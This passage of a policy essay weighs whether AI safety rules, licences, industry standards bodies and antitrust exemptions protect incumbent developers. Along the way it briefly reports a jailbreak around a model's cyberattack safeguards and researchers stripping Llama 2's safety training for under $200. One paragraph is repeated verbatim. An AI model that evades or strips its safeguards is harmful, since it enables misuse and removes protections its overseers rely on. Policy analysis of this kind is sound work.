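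But a laboratory can only test a model. If the model fails, the company still has to fix it, and leading developers have more people who know how. The laboratory could also become a bottleneck. If it can test two models at a time and each test takes a month, it can finish 24 a year, so if 30 companies apply, six have to wait until the next year. As with drug reviews, waiting would hurt start-ups most, so the order of testing would matter almost as much as the price.

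Paying for the tests through industry fees could also lead to capture, as *Certified Safe* warns. It notes that fees supply slightly more than half of the FDA's budget for the safety of medical products. In the example above, nine large companies would be paying nearly all of the laboratory's costs. A fixed levy that the legislature sets and the treasury collects would be safer than a fee that the laboratory negotiates with them. *Certified Safe* also suggests that a regulator short of staff could obtain automated tests from its more trusted developers. This would save money, but it would let incumbents write some of the tests for their future rivals.

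Sharing evidence costs less than public testing but covers less. Companies can share a test or a safeguard, but a test result for one model is weak evidence about another. The exception is a company that adapts an approved model, which could reuse the original safety case and prove only that its changes are safe. A regulator could also make leaders publish their safety methods as a condition of approval. In the earlier example, that would lower the follower's cost from $50 million to $10 million, but it might also discourage the leader from spending the $50 million unless the government paid for some of the work.

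Testing at a public laboratory would probably help entrants more than cash would, provided that the laboratory has enough capacity and states its pass criteria in advance. Neither requires loosening the limit on catastrophic risk.

### What a rule's origin can and cannot settle

Critics of strict AI limits can argue from consistency. Societies tolerate fairly large risks from older industries, which often influenced their own rules. If a society demands a far lower risk from AI, the difference may come from politics rather than a principle about safety. On this argument, the limit for AI should be as loose as the limits for other industries.

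The premises could be true without supporting that conclusion. Suppose regulators allow an old industry a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year and propose one in a million for AI. They could make the two consistent by loosening the new limit, tightening the old one or setting both somewhere in between. If lobbying produced the old limit, that is a reason to distrust it and, if anything, to tighten it. The critics would have a better case if lobbying had produced the strict limit, for example because incumbents wanted it for newcomers.

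Whether a limit is right doesn't depend on who proposed it. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a stricter limit cuts its yearly chance from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The limit then prevents expected damage of $99 million a year, and it is worth having if it costs less than that, even if a lobbyist suggested it. In practice nobody knows the probabilities this well, and people who can't do the calculation have to rely on whoever proposed the number. The proposer's self-interest is then a good reason to look for independent evidence, but not a substitute for it.

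The limits for old and new plants don't have to be equal, since retrofitting costs can justify a looser rule for old ones. The argument for consistent limits is much stronger when a new product replaces a more dangerous old one and nobody can get the old rule tightened. A strict rule for the new product may then lead to more deaths by keeping people on the old one, as may have happened with e-cigarettes and cigarettes. The argument could apply to an AI system that drives more safely than people do. It is harder to apply to a frontier model that might help someone start a pandemic, unless the model also reduces some other danger of that size.

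Older industries have clearly supplied examples for limits on catastrophic AI risk, but there is little evidence that they shaped the limits themselves. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists target failure rates from several industries' safety standards as a rough guide for AI designers. It also quotes a US military standard, according to which determining the probability of a software failure is "difficult at best". *Certified Safe* uses aircraft certification as its model, and OpenAI took the idea of safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Copying another industry's method doesn't require that industry to lobby for anything. If aircraft makers once weakened a standard that AI regulators later copied, the AI limit could be too loose as a result, rather than too strict.

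On present evidence, the leading AI developers are a much more plausible source of influence over a limit on catastrophic risk than older industries are. They helped to write the early proposals for regulating frontier AI, and some still set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company keeps a separate internal framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the law. The people who wrote the early proposals mostly came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. The affiliations listed in Anderljung and colleagues' paper include no airline, drug company or power company, although this is only one paper, and it states that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it or speak for their employers. Hospitals or law firms may well lobby over the use of AI in their own trades,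 but those rules have different aims from a limit on catastrophes. Lobbying records might still show that older industries tried to influence a particular bill.

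## The capture charge in disputes over AI licensing and testing

Since 2023, leading AI developers have asked for licences, disclosure laws and mandatory tests. Each time, critics have accused them of wanting protection from competitors.

### Altman's request for licences

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that governments license and test AI models above a certain level of capability (AI News, 2023). According to GeekWire (2023), he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

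Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, argued in an essay that June that such rules would create a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from competition by start-ups and free models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's research group Google Brain and now runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, said in October that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. He worried more about politics than prices, because if people come to get most of their information from AI assistants, whoever controls the assistants will influence what everyone reads.

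A licensing requirement is more worrying than a fixed cost such as testing, because a company can raise money to pay for tests, but an official can refuse it a licence. US airline regulators refused every new trunk airline for almost forty years. In 2023 nobody could say which test results would show that a powerful model was safe, so licensing decisions would have rested on officials' judgement. Those officials would have learned about models largely from the companies that already made them. Exempting models below a capability threshold protects small companies only until they can build a model above it.

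Compulsory testing might also have changed little for OpenAI. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) says the company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. A law requiring similar work from everyone would mainly have slowed its competitors. But OpenAI did this work when no law required it, which suggests that it thought testing was worthwhile.

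The hearing showed that an incumbent supported regulation, which is only the first of the four claims. Congress didn't create the agency, so there was no rule that OpenAI could have shaped. The burden on entrants and the harm to the public remained predictions.

In May 2025, Altman asked in testimony for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his 2023 appearance. If he had wanted licences to keep rivals out, he had more reason to want them in 2025, when OpenAI had more serious rivals. His change of emphasis is easier to explain by a fear that regulation would delay OpenAI's own models, or by a new president who opposed AI regulation.

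### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's answer

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI in a post as a "real and mysterious creature". The post prompted Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, to accuse the company of a capture strategy, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch reported.

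This argument is strongest when it is about the number of laws rather than any one law. Suppose it costs a company $100,000 to find out what one state's AI law requires and to comply. If all 50 states pass different laws, a start-up that sells nationwide would pay $5 million, compared with $100,000 under a single federal law. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports a second objection from the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, who accused AI safety groups of using their influence in California to make law for the whole country. Most of the leading American laboratories have their headquarters in California, so this is a fair complaint about democracy even if no company gains.

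Amodei (2025) replied to the accusation a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He would have preferred one federal standard, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and so has no reason to harm them.

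The exemption is a good answer for SB 53. Some other state laws, such as Colorado's 2024 law on AI in hiring and similar decisions, cover much smaller companies, but Sacks offered no evidence in his post that Anthropic was behind them. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want many start-ups that buy its models and few that build competing ones.

Amodei's remark about the exemption is also unusually direct evidence of influence, because he volunteered it. If he is right, an incumbent helped shape the clause that does the most to spare small companies. This would be influence without an unequal burden on entrants, as in the Northline life jacket example.

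### Who lobbied for and against the laws

If strict AI rules protected the leading developers, we might expect those developers to have campaigned for them. Most of them didn't.

| Measure | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Technology trade groups, including the Chamber of Progress |
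| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic | Andreessen Horowitz and a political group it helps to fund |
| EU AI Act, binding rules for general-purpose models (2023) | European Parliament | Mistral; the French, German and Italian governments |

Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047, and after legislators made some of them, it told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. KQED (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, which the company called "a solid path" to thoughtful governance. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, and asked Newsom to treat companies that followed European or federal arrangements as complying with California's.

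The largest developers and investors in start-ups both opposed SB 1047. Their opposition is strong evidence against the claim that incumbents as a group wanted the bill. It is weaker evidence on whether the bill would have burdened entrants more than incumbents, because incumbents sometimes fight rules that would help them, as the drug companies did in 1938 and 1962.

The bill also had supporters with no AI company to protect. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton had left Google, which opposed the bill, the year before. Musk, however, owned xAI, a developer that the bill might have covered. He may have supported the bill against his own commercial interest or to slow OpenAI, and his public position is consistent with either motive.

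In Europe the companies' positions changed as the law progressed. In 2022 OpenAI lobbied against classing general-purpose models as high-risk by default. By mid-2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral had agreed to sign the voluntary code that helps developers comply with the Act, while Meta had refused. Around the same time, Mistral joined dozens of European companies in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. Mistral, an entrant, had fought the rules hardest, which supports the claim that the rules burden entrants more than incumbents, but not the claim that incumbents brought them about.

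Rival political groups now spend heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future, which wants light, nationally uniform rules, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI rules. Meta has funded its own political groups.

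At the start of the 2026 election year, the side that wanted lighter rules had raised several times what Anthropic had given. Spending shows only that people tried to gain influence, but given these sums, worrying that industry will weaken AI rules is at least as reasonable as worrying that it will tighten them.

### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory tests

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough and that governments should regulate frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. He said he had not asked for this earlier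 because rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary policy that most of the compliance work could easily go to requirements of little value.

Two months later Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". Readers can check this claim against the legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his June essay.

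The framework covers only companies that develop models taking more than 10²⁵ operations to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and California has no spending test.

A well-funded entrant can therefore fall under the framework before it has any customers. Suppose the challenger from the earlier example, with $30 million in revenue, spends $1.1 billion on research in a year. It would be exempt from California's main duties but not from the framework's. If the framework's duties cost $20 million a year, they would equal two-thirds of the challenger's revenue, compared with 0.1 percent for the incumbent with $20 billion in revenue. But $20 million is less than 2 percent of the challenger's research spending, so investors who can fund the research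 could probably fund compliance too. A challenger that spent $900 million a year on research could pay for six of the $140 million training runs described earlier without taking on any of these duties.

Other provisions help different companies:

| Provision | Whom it favours |
|---|---|
| Exemption below both financial tests | Small and medium-sized entrants |
| Fines that rise with worldwide revenue | Smaller covered developers |
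| The same reports and outside evaluations for every covered developer | The largest developers |
| A ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation | Developers that already have models on sale |
| Channels for reporting distillation | Developers with the best models |

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a better one, which lets a follower catch up cheaply. Under the framework, covered developers would tell the government and one another about unauthorised distillation and what they do to prevent it. The safety reason is that a copy may keep a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. But the provision would also protect the leaders' advantage when the copied skills are harmless. It is the part of the framework that most resembles what a company worried about competition would ask for.

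Amodei also wrote in August that the testing process Anthropic had recommended to the government tests frontier models more strictly than weaker ones. The June framework allows this but doesn't require it. It would hold equally capable models to equal standards, and it sets out no lighter duties for a covered developer that is behind the frontier. A developer must publish a full report when a new model is materially more capable than its own earlier ones, so a developer that is catching up would have to publish one with nearly every release.

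The framework might later cover smaller companies, since it suggests a yearly review of which developers the law covers and, if dangerous models become cheaper to train, a threshold based on capabilities. These measures are sensible if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but they make the exemption for smaller companies less secure.

Amodei's claim is therefore accurate for companies below the thresholds. It is doubtful for a well-funded challenger just above them, which would have nearly the same duties as Anthropic with far less revenue. Such a challenger is also the most likely kind of company to threaten Anthropic's position. This does not show that Anthropic designed the thresholds to cover such companies, because a spending test is also the obvious way to cover a laboratory that trains dangerous models but has not yet sold anything.

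### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the same month as Amodei's essay, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

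The government had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* attributes the tip to Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also develops its own models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without one. The company repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair legal process based on technical facts, and said this order did not meet that standard.

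The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) says that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. It also says that the department could reimpose the controls. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

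Some observers thought Anthropic had brought this on itself. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a company describing its product "as a munition in every press release" should expect a government to believe it. *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by the free-market campaigner Jon Decker, goes further and treats the order as the result of a capture scheme that went wrong.

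Anthropic's warnings and its public request for a blocking power probably made such controls easier to imagine. But there are other explanations. The administration had been in a dispute with the company since February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Anthropic had refused contract terms that could have allowed their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kahn reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment.

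On the four claims, the order looks very little like protection for an incumbent. Anthropic opposed it, any influence it had was indirect and unwelcome, and the burden fell on a company worth $965 billion while competing models stayed on sale. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the order also did little for public safety. The episode shows that a company that asks for government control over releases can't count on directing that control. Anthropic's intent remains unclear, because a failed attempt at capture would look similar.

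The order was too brief to do much visible damage. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August, though it might have risen faster without the interruption. A start-up with only one product could have lost far more from nineteen days without revenue.

Decker also fears that governments will reserve the best models for favoured companies. This happened for a few days when the department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 before anyone else. A cybersecurity start-up outside that group would have faced a barrier to entry in its own market, even if it had no wish to train a model. People debating AI licensing usually consider competition between developers but overlook competition between the developers' customers.

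### The "DMV for AI"

The August dispute began on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Baker's claim was second-hand, and even if it was accurate, it would not show who wrote a rule or whom it burdened.

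Amodei replied to Baker in the X post quoted earlier that AI concentrates power whether or not anyone regulates it, because models improve with more computing power and few companies can afford the most. He argued that open models help somewhat, but people still need chips to run them. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power, as courts protect weak people better than mobs do. The R Street Institute views the market similarly but reaches the opposite conclusion. It expects lawmakers to rely on the few firms that control the computing power and data, and so to produce "guardrails that double as moats".

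Both could be right about the market. A legislator has to ask how much concentration a rule would add to what would exist anyway. A law that exempts all but the largest developers may add little directly, while a licensing agency with wide discretion could add a lot.

Both could be right about the market. A legislator has to ask how much concentration a rule would add to what would exist anyway. A law that exempts all but the largest developers may add little directly, while a licensing agency with wide discretion could add a lot.

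The complaint about queues fits the comparison with aircraft better than it fits Anthropic's text. An aircraft maker must wait for a certificate before it sells a new type. Under the June framework, a developer publishes its results when it releases a model, and outside evaluators regularly review its risk reports. The agency can act if the developer skipped a step or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, but no provision makes every model wait for approval. The framework would require companies to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage, though it acknowledges that a mature group of such evaluators doesn't exist yet. Companies might therefore have to queue for evaluators if there were too few.

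A queue for approval could badly hurt the leading developers. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's argument that laboratories recover much of the enormous cost of a frontier model in its first few months, before rivals catch up and prices fall. Suppose a model earns 70 percent of its total revenue in three months at the frontier. If approval takes one of those months, the developer loses about 23 percent of the total, compared with 10 percent if the same revenue came in evenly over ten months. A follower whose model was never at the frontier has no such revenue peak to lose, although it may have less cash to survive the wait.

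Sacks had made the argument about China before. In June he warned against "an FDA for AI", arguing that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In July he used the performance of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to defend "permissionless innovation" (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)). In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason.

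A required wait before release would shrink the American lead by less than it might seem, if developers kept working during the wait. If every American model came out one month late, the lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, not by another month with each model. A rule that stopped training could shrink the lead further, because the lost time could add up. This argument is about whether a rule harms the public, and it would be just as strong if every AI company opposed the rule.

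Kahn replied to Sacks that regulated industries can stay competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, and he doubts that regulation is the main reason the car industry is concentrated. The restaurants show that safety rules need not destroy competition, but they are a poor guide to AI, since opening one costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Aircraft manufacturing, which Amodei chose as his model, is a closer comparison, but Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large passenger jets. The main cause is probably the many billions of dollars it costs to develop a new jet, rather than certification.

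In September Sacks told the companies that if they think AI is moving too fast, they can slow down without anyone's permission (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). A voluntary delay, like Anthropic's later six-week postponement of training, is some evidence of sincerity, but it works less well as a substitute for a rule. A leader that pauses alone loses its lead to companies that don't, and the danger then comes from their models instead. A company will ask for a rule that binds its rivals whether it sincerely wants everyone to slow down or wants to hold those rivals back.

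### The accusers' interests

The people who make the charge often have money at stake too. Sacks invested in Silicon Valley for years before he joined the White House, according to Lichtenberg's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025). Baker is the chief investment officer of Atreides Management, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World*. Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side of the 2025 exchange, ran a competing laboratory. When LeCun attacked the leading developers in 2023, his employer was giving away models that competed with theirs. Andreessen's firm has invested in both OpenAI and start-ups, so it has interests on both sides.

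Anthropic's defenders aren't all neutral either. Reid Hoffman called the company "one of the good guys" in 2025, and Nolan reports that Hoffman's firm had invested in it.

The earlier calculation about self-interested warnings also applies to accusations of capture. Suppose an investor with no stake in AI would call a rule regulatory capture with probability 0.9 if the charge were true and 0.3 if it were false. The accusation should then triple a listener's odds that the rule is capture. For an investor who would lose money from the rule, suppose those probabilities were 0.9 and 0.75. The odds should then rise by only a fifth. In both cases, the text of the rule is better evidence than the accusation.

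Critics of corporate power, such as Noah, usually have less to gain, and they object to who writes the rules, not to the rules themselves. A company that drafts a law decides what it covers as well as how strict it is. Anthropic's framework covers four catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, copyright and discrimination. A law limited to those four risks could be strict and still protect the companies if legislators then believed they had dealt with AI, or if the law overrode state laws on everything else.

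Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading companies, made different proposals on state laws in June. Anthropic's framework would let Congress override them only if the federal law were at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures, and only on the matters the federal law covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan, published eight days before Anthropic's, worked out the override of state law far more fully than the methods of measurement, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. If Congress enacted the override first, states would lose their power to regulate before a working federal system replaced it. Every developer subject to state law would gain, and the largest would gain most, because current state laws place the heaviest duties on them.

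## Industry standards bodies, antitrust exemptions and limits on open models

In June 2026 Google published a plan for federal AI governance, alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's plan proposed a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms and charges them for it. Thomas (2026), who had proposed the same model in April, describes how quickly the idea spread. In July Hassabis called for such a body in a personal essay and told Axios he wanted it running before the end of the year.

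### The planned Standards Authority

Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts to review the most powerful models. The federal government would oversee the board, and industry would pay for most of its work. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

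The plan soon lost its government role when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. In late September the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, but nobody had set out what it could do to a developer that ignored its standards.

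Some competitors object to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Hadas Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but worries about who drafts them, which companies have a say and whom they serve (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

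A private standard binds nobody until a law, an insurer or a large customer relies on it. If Illinois accepted only auditors certified by the Authority for its yearly audits, three companies would decide who may audit them and their rivals. They could also decide which models count as frontier models. If they wrote their existing tests into the standard, they would pay almost nothing extra to meet it, much as Mattel did with its laboratories.

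Steel companies used a safety standard to keep out a rival product in 1980. A private fire-safety association writes the National Electrical Code, which many US states and towns adopt as law. The code approved steel pipes for electrical wiring, and a maker of plastic pipes asked the association to approve plastic too. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 to 390. The plastic company sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies were not immune.

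### FINRA's record

FINRA's main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), regulated the dealers who quoted prices on Nasdaq. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

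The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervised NASD, investigated and concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers properly and had been too open to their influence. It also found that NASD had applied its admission rules unevenly to firms that planned to trade heavily through an automated system for small orders. The dealers disliked those firms because the firms' trades cost them money. The SEC's findings are unusually good evidence of capture because they cover what the regulator did as well as who gained.

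Two academics, a federal supervisor and the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers did most of the work of exposing and correcting the problem. The lawyers reached a settlement with 24 dealers that year. The Standards Authority would have no federal supervisor, and a broad antitrust exemption could also block action by antitrust lawyers. The history of NASD therefore supports Hassabis's original design more than the one the companies are now planning.

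FINRA is better protected against capture than NASD was. Members of the public outnumber industry members on its board, and small firms have reserved seats. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and has final authority over important decisions. But FINRA's own 2009 review found that it had missed several chances to uncover Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. The number of firms it regulates has fallen from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, though the financial crisis and mergers would have closed many of them anyway.

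FINRA can also put a brokerage out of business by expelling it, because brokers who deal with the public must be members. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects on constitutional grounds to giving a private AI body that kind of power. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a small brokerage, until the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body with no agency to review its decisions could not safely be given as much power as FINRA has. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) repeats the complaint that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable, but argues that one may suit AI because ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow.

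### What the antitrust exemptions would permit

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, but judge most others under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the agreement helps competition more than it harms it. An agreement to jointly develop a test for dangerous biological knowledge would probably be legal under this rule, but if companies agreed to delay better products, courts might condemn the agreement without a full analysis of its effects.

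A safety justification may not protect agreements between AI laboratories from antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Laboratories that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

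Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories even from cooperation that plainly helps the public. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to reduce that fear. The bill would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI laboratories that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

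*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The second includes common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would need government support.

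He had in mind a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Governments would have to permit the discussions but not take part in them, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down* (2026). But a waiver that covers only discussions would not protect companies that then agreed to slow down. By October companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

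| Proposal | What competitors could do together | Would it protect a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Banks–Schiff bill | Share information about threats | No |
| Amodei's narrow waiver | Hold certain safety discussions | Only the discussions |
| Broad exemption | Coordinate a slowdown of development | Yes |
| Current law, with official guidance | Joint safety research, tests and standards | Probably not |

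None of these would protect the companies in Europe. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its informal safe harbour for standards that competitors write together applies only to sustainability standards.

Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, since several executives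 can praise the same idea without having agreed to anything.

### A cartel or a safety agreement

A slowdown would suit a cartel because racing is expensive. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories share $20 billion in yearly revenue. Each spends $5 billion a year if it races and $2 billion if it moves more slowly. If only one races, it takes 80 percent of the revenue. The table shows one laboratory's yearly profit in each case.

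| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory races | $5 billion | $11 billion |
| Laboratory slows down | $2 billion | $8 billion |

Each laboratory earns more by racing, whatever the other does, but both would earn $3 billion more if they slowed down together. The argument that no company can safely slow down alone is therefore also an argument for forming a cartel.

The two differ in their effect on everyone else. Suppose the slowdown deprives customers of improvements worth $4 billion a year. It is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point, which prevents $10 billion in expected damage, but not if it cuts the chance by only a tenth of a point, which prevents $1 billion. The laboratories gain the same $3 billion each in both cases. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial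 advantage". Critics could quote this as a description of a cartel, and supporters could quote it as the reason companies might agree.

There is some evidence that people close to the work take the safety argument seriously. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July for ways to slow AI down if necessary. These employees have a stake in their employers' profits, but a smaller one than the executives do. Karpf, who opposes letting the industry police itself, agrees that an unrestrained race for market share is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

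But companies can slow down somewhat on their own. Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for anyone. The argument is much stronger for a year-long delay, during which a competitor might take most of the customers.

A slowdown is also hard to sustain unless every important developer takes part. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, points out that Zuckerberg does not want to join one and that technology executives seem to be fiercely competitive by nature. A developer outside the agreement could take its members' customers, so the members would want a law that binds outsiders too. A sincere safety advocate would want the same law, because the outsider's model could be just as dangerous.

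The limit would then preserve the leader's position if it applied to everyone, but if it applied only at the frontier, it would slow the leader and let entrants catch up. For example, the leader's model might score 100 on some scale and a follower's 80. If nobody may improve by more than 10 points a year and the leader improves by that much, the follower can't close the 20-point gap while the limit lasts. If the limit applies only to models that score above 100, a follower that can improve by 20 points a year halves the gap in the first year.

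The Trump administration has called the request for a broad antitrust exemption "moat-digging". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that wanted a slowdown and expected Congress to take years might ask for both. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) says the companies are only pretending to need antitrust law suspended.

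Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They instead want a structure for safety talks that would serve until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. They can, for example, describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" saying whether the department would sue.

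Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One warned of a long history of anticompetitive standards that industries justified on safety grounds. An article in Lawfare suggests modelling an exemption on the existing one for sharing information about cyberattacks. That law protects the exchange of warnings and defences but not price-fixing or dividing up customers.

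An antitrust exemption for sharing threat information seems low in risk, and guidance could cover joint tests. Neither would allow a long slowdown. A law could impose one without any exemption, because companies that obey the same statute haven't made an agreement with each other. The law would also bind Meta, and legislators rather than the leading laboratories would choose the form of the limit, though Congress may not act in time.

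### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall downloaded copies if it discovers a dangerous flaw, whereas a company that only sells access to its model can switch the model off. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

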